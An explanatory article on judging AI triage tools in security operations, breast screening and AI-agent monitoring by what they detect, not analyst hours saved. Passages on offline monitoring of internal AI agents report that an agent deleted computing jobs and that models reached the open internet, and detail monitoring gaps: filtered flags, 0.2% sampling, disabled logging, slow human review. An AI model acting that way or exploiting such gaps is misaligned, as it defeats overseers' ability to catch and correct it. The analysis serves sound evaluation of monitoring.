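# Measuring AI monitoring tools by what they detect rather than by analyst time saved

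## How an AI triage system passes alerts to people

In AI triage, a machine-learning model decides which items in a large stream a person will read, in what order, and which will go unread. The items may be security alerts, X-ray images or records of what other AI systems have done. The organisation is looking for something rare and harmful, such as an intruder on its network, a cancer, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that deletes files it should have left alone. These are the real cases, and nearly everything else in the stream is harmless.

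Organisations use AI triage tools because their staff cannot read everything. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees at the AI company would need half their working week to read all the output of their AI agents. Breast screening programmes face a worldwide shortage of radiologists. A tool that reduces the reading is useful, and buyers often judge it by the hours it saves. Those hours alone do not show whether the tool does its job, because it can also save time by closing alerts that were real. Judging how well it works requires knowing where it sits in the process and what passes through it.

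### From detector to action

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The team works from records of events, such as logins, web requests and programs starting. Large companies collect tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). Detectors, mostly fixed rules and statistical models, check the events and raise alerts.

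Suppose an intruder runs a program that guesses the names of hidden folders on a company's web server. Most guesses fail, and each failure writes an error to the server's log. A detector with a rule for such errors raises an alert containing the time, the machine and the line from the log. Some systems combine related detections before raising an alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes one in which detectors turn events into signals, and a fusion step joins signals about the same machine or account into one alert. That system takes about a microsecond to check an event against a known attack pattern, while a large language model takes 0.9 to 6 seconds to triage an alert. The model is too slow to process the events themselves, so it receives only what the detectors have picked out.

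The triage model receives the alert and may search the logs for related activity, such as what else the same address did in that hour. It then escalates the alert to a person or closes it, usually with a short reason. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) presents a prototype in which the model escalated an attempt to exploit a software flaw on an important web server. The model closed another alert, about a suspicious program name in a web request, because the request came from an automated software-building system and nothing else about it looked malicious.

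Triage used to be the work of junior staff. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes the usual division of labour: tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate those that look serious, and tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for attackers that no alert has revealed. Much of what tier 1 sees is routine. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company activity and drew a sample of 1,247 alerts. The most common kind was a successful login to a mail server, which accounted for 433 alerts, and none of these was an attack. They also point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so the person or model doing the tier 1 work often makes the final decision on it.

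Escalated alerts wait in a queue, where the tool may rank them. The number of alerts analysts have time to review is their review budget. An analyst who reads the alert about the web server can dismiss it, pass it to tier 2, or immediately block the intruder's address.

In breast cancer screening, every woman who attends gets the same X-ray images, so there is no separate detector. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German programme, in which the clinic takes two images of each breast and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the images still seem suspicious after the conference, the clinic calls the woman back for tests such as ultrasound or MRI. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program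 Through Artificial Intelligence* reports interim figures from a Swedish trial in which screening found five or six cancers per 1,000 women. About 2% of the women screened were called back, and roughly a quarter of those called back had cancer.

Most organised screening programmes in Europe use two readers. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes how an AI could replace one of them, fully or in part, by sorting examinations into low and high risk before anyone reads them. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* mentions proposals to have only one radiologist, or none, read the low-risk examinations. A 2023 simulation listed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* tested having none read them. It counted any examination with an AI score of 3 or less as negative, and two radiologists read the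 rest. The researchers chose this threshold in advance to remove about half of all examinations from reading.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the GEMINI study, which reversed the order. Two people read every examination, and the AI then checked the ones they had cleared. If the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again. An AI used this way cannot close a case, but it can catch a cancer that people overlooked, and it adds some reading.

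Companies that build AI now run a similar process on their own agents. Each agent leaves a transcript of its actions, and a second model, the monitor, reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones. People then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do (GovAI, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*). This monitoring is called "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted.

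Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a further stage between the monitor and the people. This stage removes common false alarms, about 95% of the flags from one of the company's monitors, and summarises the rest so that the most worrying transcripts reach researchers, who read about 50 a week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compares that number with Anthropic's published figure of roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, from a total that the paper puts at 50 to 100 million. People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000.

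Anthropic also monitors for misuse by customers, and the model that held the conversation does some of the triage. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that after each response, Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. Claude also adds a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review.

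### Two tools and one month of alerts

Suppose a security operations centre receives 100,000 alerts in a month, of which 100 are real. For simplicity, each real alert here is a separate attack, although in practice one attack often sets off several. The prevalence, or share of alerts that are real, is then 0.1%. This is a generous assumption, since Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

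The centre is choosing between two triage tools. Tool A escalates 2,000 alerts, of which 60 are real, while Tool B escalates 6,000, of which 95 are real. A confusion table shows how many real alerts and false alarms each tool escalated, and how many of each it did not.

| Tool A | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalated | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |
| Closed | 40 | 97,960 | 98,000 |
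| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

| Tool B | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalated | 95 | 5,905 | 6,000 |
| Closed | 5 | 93,995 | 94,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Each standard measure is one cell of such a table divided by another cell or by a total. The last column below adds a tool that closes every alert without analyzing it.

| Measure | Definition | Tool A | Tool B | Close everything |
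|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | Share of real attacks that the tool escalates | 60% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of escalated alerts that are real | 3.0% | 1.6% | none escalated |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless alerts that the tool escalates | 1.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| False omission rate | Share of closed alerts that were real | 0.04% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of closed alerts that were harmless | 99.96% | 99.995% | 99.9% |
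| Accuracy | Share of all alerts that the tool handles correctly | 98.0% | 94.1% | 99.9% |

Tool A misses 40 attacks and tool B misses 5, but only the recall row shows how large that difference is. A vendor could truthfully say of either tool that more than 99.9% of the alerts it closes are harmless.

The negative predictive value looks excellent because almost all the alerts were harmless. A tool that closed alerts at random would score about 99.9%, so useful differences appear only between 99.9% and 100%, and rounding to a whole number turns every score in that range into 100%. Dividing the false omission rate by the prevalence gives a figure that is easier to interpret. An alert that tool A has closed is 41% as likely to be an attack as an alert drawn at random from the whole month. For tool B, the figure is about 5%.

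Accuracy ranks the tools in the wrong order for anyone who wants to find attacks, because it counts every error equally. Tool B catches 35 more attacks than Tool A but also escalates 3,965 more harmless alerts, so its accuracy is lower. The tool that closes every alert has higher accuracy than either, even though it catches no attacks.

Tool A also has higher precision, though both figures are low, as they usually are when harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 999 to 1. Choosing B means reading 4,000 more alerts a month to catch 35 more attacks, or about 114 extra alerts for each extra attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does, which the tables don't show.

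### Four places where a real case can be lost

A real case can be lost if the detector never flags it, the AI closes it, or a person dismisses it or reads it too late. Of these losses, the recall figures above include only the cases the AI closes.

An attack that matches no detection rule does not appear in the confusion table. If 25 more attacks that month had set off no alert, tool B's 95 catches would be 76% of all attacks instead of 95%, and no improvement to tool B could catch those 25. Such gaps can occur even with a strong detector. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous content in contractors' chats and the logging, so no flag reached a reviewer. Sampling has a similar effect. Anthropic's risk report shows that one of its monitors read only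 0.2% of the internal traffic that showed signs of tool use but came from outside the most common agent software.

Tool A loses 40 attacks and tool B loses 5 because the AI closes the alerts before a person sees them. In a system with several automated stages, any stage can close an alert. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and Anthropic's monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a person. The company thinks this is probably because its filtering stage focuses on more serious kinds of risk. Counting the monitor's flags would have recorded both incidents as successes, which is why GovAI asks companies to report how many test attacks reach human review.

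After an alert is escalated, a person must still recognise the attack. If analysts recognise nine in ten of the attacks they read, team recall (the share of real cases that the AI and its readers catch together) is 54% with tool A and about 86% with tool B. Similarly, in German screening clinics, one radiologist may mark a cancer as suspicious and the consensus conference may then clear it.

A correct detection can fail to prevent harm if the response comes too late. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. They quote OpenAI's account of an incident in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Delays also grow when many flags arrive together.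 At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take about two years to read, although Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

### Why a missed case leaves no trace

When a triage tool closes an alert, it logs the time, the alert's number and the verdict, but not whether the verdict was right. Tool A closed 98,000 alerts during the month, and 40 of them were attacks. An analyst who reread its closed alerts at random would find one attack in every 2,450 on average. For tool B it would be one in 18,800, so analysts would have to reread more alerts to measure how well the better tool performs.

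The software that tracks alerts already records how many were closed and how long one usually takes to read. Multiplying the two gives the analyst time saved, which can be calculated the same day. This calculation doesn't require anyone to check whether the closures were correct.

Some misses come to light later. A cancer missed at screening keeps growing, and *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* notes that it appears either as an interval cancer, which a doctor diagnoses between two screening rounds, or at a later stage in the next round. The clinic can then re-examine the old images. An intruder who copies a database and leaves may give the victim no later sign of the miss.

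AI companies keep transcripts and could in principle review all of them. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that having people read the traffic its classifiers did not flag is impractical because of the volume and may intrude on users' privacy. Models can review the transcripts instead, though running them costs money. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, the company searched those transcripts in 2026 for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, and selected 9.2 million for closer review. One of the incidents it found in August had happened in January.

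## What analyst time saved measures and what it leaves out

Three measures of time saved are common. Mean time to resolve is the average time from opening an incident (a bundle of related alerts) to marking it resolved. Hours reclaimed, another name for analyst time saved, is the number of closed alerts multiplied by the usual time spent reading one. The autonomous closure rate is the share of alerts the tool closes without a person.

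Companies that sell triage tools advertise all three. Torq's *AI SOC Metrics That Actually Matter* (SOC stands for "security operations centre") recommends them to buyers and gives examples from customers. One customer saved six to seven analyst hours a day, and another automated all its tier 1 alert handling within a month. Torq also tells buyers to track the accuracy of automatic closures, and suggests running the AI beside human analysts for the first three months to compare their decisions. But it gives no error rate for its benchmark closure rates of 55% to 100%. Its "escalation accuracy" covers only the cases the AI passes to a person, so an attack the AI wrongly closes cannot lower the score.

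Some vendors also convert the benefits into money. A study by the research firm Forrester, published by Microsoft, projects a return of 99% to 348% on Microsoft's Security Copilot. The projection is for an imaginary company with a 20-person security team. Forrester constructed this company from four interviews and a survey of 307 decision-makers.

Medical researchers also measure time saved, but they tend to report detection rates alongside it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, finds that the 20 on screening and triage emphasised both time and efficiency and detection rates. The Swedish breast screening trial, for instance, reported both a 44% cut in reading workload and the number of cancers found.

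A tool can save an analyst's time by making each alert quicker to deal with, or by closing alerts so that the analyst never sees them. Microsoft has studied a product of each type.

### Microsoft's study of Security Copilot

Microsoft's Security Copilot speeds up incident response by summarising incidents, explaining suspicious scripts, writing log searches and suggesting next steps. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, used 180 days of records from Microsoft's security software to examine Copilot's effect on working security teams.

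They compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 that did not. To choose the comparison group, they estimated each organisation's probability of adopting from its industry, country, software licences and similar facts, then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose probability was closest. Two adopters shared a match. The 177 organisations supplied 95,522 incidents, 52,698 of them from adopters.

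The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in non-adopters' resolution time from the change in adopters' resolution time over the same period. If attackers have a quiet month and everyone works faster, the subtraction removes that effect. Before adoption, resolution times were similar, at 58 minutes per incident for adopters and 53 for non-adopters.

| Month after adoption | Adopters' resolution time, relative to non-adopters | p-value |
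|---|---:|---:|
| First | 3.0% longer | 0.82 |
| Second | 12.9% shorter | 0.40 |
| Third and later | 30.1% shorter | 0.049 |

Only the last estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, and barely so. A 30% cut from 58 minutes is about 17 minutes per incident, but given the standard error, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50%. The researchers varied their assumptions in five ways and got estimates between 23% and 32%, one of which was significant at 5%. They suggest that organisations need time to learn the tool, which would explain the slow start.

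Bono and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their study is that organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot. A security team might buy Copilot in the same month that a bigger budget lets it hire more analysts, and the new analysts would account for some of the speedup. The organisations that gain most from the tool are also the most likely to buy it.

The result depends on how the study measures time as well as on who adopted Copilot. The clock starts when an analyst opens the incident, so the study doesn't count time spent waiting in the queue or incidents that nobody opened. The main analysis also drops every incident that took more than 12 hours, because shift changes and new priorities can prolong those regardless of Copilot. That is a reasonable choice for measuring speed (raising the limit to two days gave 32%), but it probably excludes some long investigations of serious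 attacks.

More importantly, the study did not check whether the resolutions were right. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an attack after five minutes, the record shows a quick resolution. Real attacks usually take longer to resolve than false alarms because somebody has to disconnect machines and remove malicious files, so missing attacks lowers the average resolution time.

Suppose a team handles 95 false alarms at 20 minutes each and 5 attacks at 8 hours each. The mean time is 43 minutes. If the analysts mistake three of the attacks for false alarms and close them in 20 minutes each, the mean falls to 29 minutes, a 32% improvement. Bono and colleagues worked with the logarithms of the times, which would shrink this improvement to about 9%. Missing more attacks would still have improved the measure, though nothing suggests that Copilot's users did so.

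Microsoft researchers followed this up in 2025 with a similar analysis of four other measures and found improvements among adopters. The measures were the number of alerts per incident, the time to classify a warning about leaking data, the time to resolve conflicts between device settings, and the probability that someone reopens a resolved incident. The last of these is the closest either study of live operations comes to checking the analysts' decisions.

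Analysts reopen a wrongly closed case only if someone notices the mistake, such as when a second alert fires on the same machine or an employee complains again. If an intruder causes no further alerts or complaints, the case stays closed. A falling reopening rate can therefore mean that analysts make fewer mistakes or that they find fewer of them. If a team wrongly closes 40 attacks and notices a quarter of them, it reopens 10. If it notices only one in ten, it reopens 4, and the measure improves by 60% even though the team made the same number of mistakes.

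### Accuracy in Microsoft's randomised trials

Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* reports a trial that randomly assigned half of 147 security professionals to use Copilot on set tasks, which avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to adopt a tool. Those with Copilot were 22% faster and 7% more accurate overall. They were 12% more accurate at analysing scripts, and their incident summaries contained 49% more of the facts. This is good evidence that an assistant can speed people up without making their work worse.

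*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) lists four tasks: incident summarisation, script analysis, incident report and guided response. They came from two scenarios, a ransomware attack and a fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a summary, so the accuracy figure shows how well they understood an attack they had already been given. The test included no harmless incidents, so it could not show whether Copilot helps an analyst pick out the one real attack among many false alarms.

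*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a later trial that comes much closer to triage. It tested a Microsoft product that reads emails employees have reported as suspicious and closes the ones it judges harmless. The 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails from a pool of 93 real reports, 11 of which were malicious. A control group saw the emails in random order. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the suspicious emails first. A third group got the same order but wasn't told that an AI had produced it.

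The analysts judged all 25 emails, including those the agent had cleared. This let Bono calculate what would have happened if the agent had closed the cleared emails without an analyst reading them, as the product does in practice. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono created some by switching its verdict and attaching a plausible explanation. These mistakes simulated an agent with 80% recall and 80% precision, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's own measurements on large random samples.

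| | Analysts alone | With a faultless agent | With an 80% agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious emails caught per analyst minute, relative to analysts alone | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Team recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |

The paper's headline figure of 6.5 is for the faultless agent. In the least favourable case, with an 80% agent and a queue in which one email in five is malicious, the factor is 3.1. Most of the gain comes from emails that analysts no longer read. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the agent's sorting and closing, and 17% to its verdicts and explanations.

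With the 80% agent, recall is 9 points lower than for analysts working alone. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduces the difference to 4 points, which is not statistically significant. The data do not support Bono's conclusion that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. With a p-value of 0.50, the estimated 4-point loss is compatible with a true loss of about 15 points or a gain of 7 or 8. The trial is therefore too small to show whether recall stays within about 3 points of the manual level, which was one of Bono's research questions.

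Analysts working with the agent would also probably catch fewer malicious emails than analysts working alone. The agent passes on 80% of the malicious emails and the analysts recognise 88% of those, so together they catch about 70%, compared with 79% for analysts alone. The agent would need a recall of about 90% to close that gap. Having people reread the emails the agent closed would recover only part of the difference, because analysts who could see the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group.

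Catches per analyst minute combines detection and time, but it ignores the alerts the tool closed, including any attacks among them. It equals precision divided by the minutes spent on each alert. In the example month of 100,000 alerts and 100 attacks, if each alert takes 10 minutes to read, tool A produces 60 catches in 333 hours, or 0.18 an hour, and tool B produces 95 catches in 1,000 hours, or 0.095 an hour. Tool A scores almost twice as high even though it misses 35 more attacks. A tool that correctly escalated one alert and closed the other 99,999 would score 6 an hour.

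### The argument from the tool that closes everything

The case against judging triage tools by time saved runs as follows.

1. A triage tool saves the time that people would have spent on the alerts it closes.
2. Closing one more alert therefore always adds to the time saved, whether or not the alert was real.
3. So the tool that saves the most time closes everything, and it catches no attacks.
4. Vendors and buyers adjust a tool to improve the figure they judge it by.
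5. Judging by time saved alone therefore pushes tools towards closing real attacks.

The first three steps are close to arithmetic. Reading all 100,000 alerts would take 16,667 hours. Tool B saves 94% of that, tool A saves 98%, and closing everything saves 100%. For a centre with ten analysts, most of this saving is hypothetical, because 16,667 hours is a month's work for about 100 full-time analysts. This is a further weakness of hours reclaimed as a measure, but it doesn't change the ranking of the tools.

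Step 4 is the most open to doubt. Nobody would buy a tool that closes every alert, and a vendor whose product misses a famous break-in can expect to lose customers. Buyers also ask about accuracy, as Torq advises them to. The strength of these pressures depends on what buyers can see. They would notice a tool that never escalated anything, but would find it much harder to tell 60% recall from 95%, because missed attacks leave so little trace. If a vendor makes the tool slightly more likely to close alerts, the hours saved go up the same day, and the vendor may never hear about the extra misses. Microsoft's studies don't address whether vendors act on this incentive, although AI agents do close alerts about real attacks in tests.

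The argument is also only against using time saved as the sole measure. If two tools have the same recall, the one that leaves analysts less to read is better, so time saved is the right way to choose between them. It is harder to choose when the faster tool misses more.

### What a missed attack has to cost

One way to choose between the tools is to estimate the harm from a missed attack in analyst-hours. At 10 minutes each, the 4,000 extra alerts that tool B escalates take 667 hours to read, or about 19 hours for each of the 35 extra attacks it catches. Tool B is the better choice if a missed attack does the organisation more harm than losing about 19 analyst-hours would. Otherwise, tool A is better.

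The same division works for any pair of options, including the two extremes.

| Option | Hours of reading | Attacks missed | Cheapest option if a missed attack costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Close everything | 0 | 100 | under 5.6 hours |
| Tool A | 333 | 40 | 5.6 to 19 hours |
| Tool B | 1,000 | 5 | 19 to 3,133 hours |
| Read everything | 16,667 | 0 | over 3,133 hours |

The table's figures are for analysts who recognise every attack they read. If analysts recognise nine in ten, the break-even point between the two tools rises from 19 hours to 21.

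Nineteen hours, or about $1,900 at $100 an hour, is less time than five people would use if they spent half a day cleaning up after an intruder. But the figure is an average over all missed attacks, including those that other defences stop and those that do no harm. If only one missed attack in a hundred does any harm, that one has to cost more than $190,000, the equivalent of 1,900 hours, before tool B pays for itself. A serious ransomware attack could easily cost that much, but a hijacked mailbox that sends some spam probably would not.

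The break-even also depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of the 100,000 alerts were attacks instead of 100, and both tools kept their recall and false-positive rates, tool B would catch only 3.5 more attacks for nearly the same extra reading, and the break-even would be about 190 hours.

The weight given to catching an attack has to suit the mix of alerts, and an organisation can easily get it wrong. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts' pay depended partly on points, with four for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. A fifth of the emails were malicious, so an analyst who called everything harmless would have earned half the points. In the example month, the same scoring would give the most points to closing every alert (99,900), followed by tool A (98,200) and tool B (94,375).

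The alternative is to set a minimum recall first and then choose the tool that needs the least reading among those that reach it. With a minimum of 90%, tool A is ruled out however many hours it saves. This method doesn't require an estimate of how much harm an attack would do, which is an advantage when one attack in a thousand does most of the damage. It also suits cases where a miss would harm someone other than the people who save time, as when a hospital saves a radiologist's hours and a patient bears the risk.

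A minimum recall still implies a value, in analyst time, for each missed attack. Anyone who rejects tool A in favour of tool B is treating a missed attack as worth more than 19 hours, whether or not they have done the division. A minimum also takes no account of how rare attacks are, so it would still favour tool B at a break-even of 190 hours. It can also let a one-point difference in recall decide the choice, so that a tool with 89% recall loses to one with 90% that needs ten times the reading. With only 100 known attacks to test on, a score of 95% is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 89% to 98%, so even tool B has not clearly met the minimum.

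For most security teams the minimum seems the safer rule, because they know least about the cost of a missed attack. The break-even is a useful check on the minimum, because a team that cannot estimate that cost can often still judge whether it is more than 19 hours.

### When saving time finds more attacks

The best defence of time saved as a measure is that many security teams do not get through their work. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate, from a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. If nobody opens an incident, any attack in it is missed, just as it would be if an AI had closed the incident.

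Suppose a team handles 33% of its incidents, and a tool cuts the time each one takes by 30%. The team can now handle 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many, or 47% of its incidents. If attacks are spread evenly through the incidents and analysts recognise 90% of those they read, the share of attacks they catch rises from 30% to 42%. If the faster pace lowers recognition to 80%, they still catch 38%. Recognition would have to fall below 63% for the team to catch fewer attacks than it did without the tool. On these assumptions, a measure of speed is a fair guide to detection, and refusing a tool because it makes analysts slightly less careful would be a mistake.

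The result depends heavily on attacks being spread evenly across incidents, and they probably aren't, because analysts open the most alarming incidents first. If the third that they already handle contains 80% of the attacks, the extra 14% of incidents, drawn from the rest, contain only about 4% of the attacks. A fall in recognition from 90% to 85% would then cancel the gain.

The argument also holds only if analysts spend the saved time on the backlog. An organisation may instead cut staff or give analysts other work. Torq suggests telling company boards that the recovered hours went into hunting for hidden intruders. Such hunting could also raise detection, perhaps by more than reading the backlog would, but resolution times don't measure this. Bono and colleagues did not report whether Copilot's adopters got through more incidents, so their study does not show how adopters used the 17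 minutes.

A shortage of analysts can even reverse the choice between tools A and B. The break-even calculation assumed that the centre could supply the extra 667 hours. If it has only 500 hours a month, its analysts can read 3,000 alerts. That covers everything tool A escalates, including 60 attacks, but only half of what tool B escalates. Unless B ranks its alerts well, that half contains about 48 attacks, so the centre would find more attacks with tool A despite its lower recall.

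### Time saved for the urgent case

A triage tool can shorten the wait for an urgent case by moving it to the front of the queue, even if it saves the analyst no time. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* measured the time taken to produce a report separately from the total time until the report was ready. The AI-assisted workflow shortened the total time by more than the production time, although the study could not separate the effect of triage from the effects of report templates or other changes.

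The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared more than 87 tools that move urgent images up a radiologist's list. Its researchers built a model called QuCAD to estimate how long patients wait with and without such a tool. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, describe its inputs:

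- the share of patients who have the urgent condition
- the AI's recall and false-positive rate
- how often new images arrive, and how many of them are emergencies that interrupt everything else
- how long an image takes to read, and how many radiologists are reading

The simplest version, in Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, has one radiologist, no emergencies and the same average reading time for every image. It needs only a short calculation. The load is the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up. If images arrive at random and reading times vary in the standard way that the model assumes, then

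average wait = reading time × load / (1 − load).

With 10 minutes per image and a load of 80%, the average wait is 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40 minutes. AI tools cleared by the FDA typically have about 95% recall and an 11% false-positive rate. If 10% of patients have the condition, such a tool flags 9.5% of all images correctly and 9.9% wrongly, or 19.4% in total. The radiologist interrupts any unflagged image to read a flagged one, so flagged images wait only for each other. Their load is 0.8 × 0.194 = 0.155, so their average wait is 10 × 0.155/0.845 = 1.8 minutes.

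The radiologist still reads the same images at the same speed, so the average wait over all patients stays at 40 minutes. Flagged images are read sooner, so the average wait for unflagged images rises to 49 minutes. Of the patients with the condition, the 95% whom the AI flags wait 1.8 minutes and the 5% whom it misses wait 49, which averages 4.2. This saves patients with the condition 36 minutes on average, the same figure Thompson and colleagues show in their 2024 paper. The radiologist saves no time, and the patients whom the AI misses wait 9 minutes longer than they would have without it.

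Thirty-six minutes can matter a great deal when a stroke is caused by a blockage in a large artery. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis in which, for every 15 minutes sooner that patients were treated, 3.9% more of them had less disability.

The benefit depends mostly on how busy the clinic is. With the same AI, the formula gives a saving of about 3 minutes at a load of 30% and 82 minutes at 90%. Adding a radiologist reduces the benefit because images already wait less. Flagging too many images also reduces it, and an AI that flagged every image would leave the order unchanged. *Evaluation of CADt Devices Using Queueing Theory* (Samuelson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) finds that these tools work best when they move a small share of images forward in a busy clinic.

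A field test supports this. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,252 scans for blood clots in the lungs at one academic medical centre, before and after it introduced a triage tool. For patients who had a clot, the average time from scan to first report during working hours fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7. At nights and weekends, when images arrived more slowly, it fell by 2.8 minutes, which was not statistically significant. QuCAD had predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at nights and weekends.

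The comparison was not randomised, and other changes at the hospital may have contributed. Time is easier to measure than missed cases, but the records can still be poor. The researchers had to discard 5,327 scans, about a third of the original set, because the records showed the report finishing before the scan did. Staff entered scan times by hand.

Patients whose condition has no AI tool may be worse off. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to several tools and diseases, under the name Multi-QuCAD. In one scenario, a radiologist reads brain scans from patients with three urgent conditions: a blocked artery, bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), and bleeding beneath the brain's outer lining (subdural haemorrhage). For the example, the paper ranks them in that order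 of urgency. One AI tool looks for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeding, but no tool looks for subarachnoid bleeding.

Their inputs include a reading time of 30 minutes, and at a load of 80% the formula above gives an average wait of 120 minutes without AI. With both tools running and all flagged scans in one fast queue, patients with a blocked artery wait about 18 minutes and those with subdural bleeding about 16. Patients with subarachnoid bleeding wait about 144 minutes, behind patients with the least urgent of the three conditions, even though their own condition is the second most urgent. A study that followed only the two targeted conditions would show a saving of more than an hour and a half for each and miss the delay of about 24 minutes for patients with subarachnoid bleeding.

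The simulations also showed that a less accurate tool can help patients with conditions it isn't designed to detect. The AI for subdural bleeding examines the same type of scan that shows subarachnoid bleeding, so its false alarms move some patients with subarachnoid bleeding up the radiologist's list. As Mastrianni and colleagues raised the AI's false-positive rate, the delay for subarachnoid bleeding shrank and eventually became a time saving. They have not yet been able to check the extended model against hospital data, and doing so would require timestamps for every condition on a radiologist's list. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has included Multi-QuCAD since May 2026, so that manufacturers and clinics can estimate such delays before they install another tool.

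Thompson and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that the same method could evaluate an AI that ranks cybersecurity threats. QuCAD would need an important change, because it assumes a load below 100%. At that load, a radiologist eventually reads every image, and the worst a patient can suffer is a delay. A security team that handles a third of its incidents has a load of about 300%, so its queue never empties, and an alert that the AI puts at the back may never be handled.

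## Setting the alert threshold when real cases are rare

A security team that cannot read its whole queue has to decide where to stop reading, and a screening clinic has to decide which women to call back. Most triage models give each item a score to guide these decisions. An item becomes an alert if its score reaches a threshold that the vendor or the user sets.

Transpara is a commercial program that reads mammograms. Version 1.7.1 gives each suspicious spot a score up to 100, and the highest becomes the examination's score, according to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*. The vendor labels scores up to 42 as low risk, 43 to 74 as intermediate and 75 or more as elevated. A clinic could flag only the elevated examinations, or the intermediate ones too.

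Lowering a threshold adds items to the flagged group and removes none, so recall and the false-positive rate can only rise or stay the same. Tools A and B from the example month could be the same model at two thresholds, with tool B using the lower one.

Iris Chen, Hannah Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured this trade-off on 26,693 mammograms that radiologists read between 2010 and 2019. They used a state cancer registry to find which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) gives the results for the radiologists and for the AI working alone.

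| | Recall | Call-back rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% |
| AI, flagging elevated risk only | 74.4% | 14.0% |
| AI, flagging intermediate and elevated risk | 94.0% | 41.8% |

The AI's call-back rates are hypothetical because they assume a clinic would call back every woman the AI flagged. The published figures imply that about 0.6% of the women had cancer, so lowering the AI's threshold would mean roughly 230 more call-backs for each extra cancer found. At the higher threshold, the AI found fewer cancers than the radiologists while flagging almost twice as many women. The comparison probably favours the radiologists a little, because the women they called back had tests that could confirm a cancer. A cancer that only the AI flagged counted only if it was diagnosed some other way within the year.

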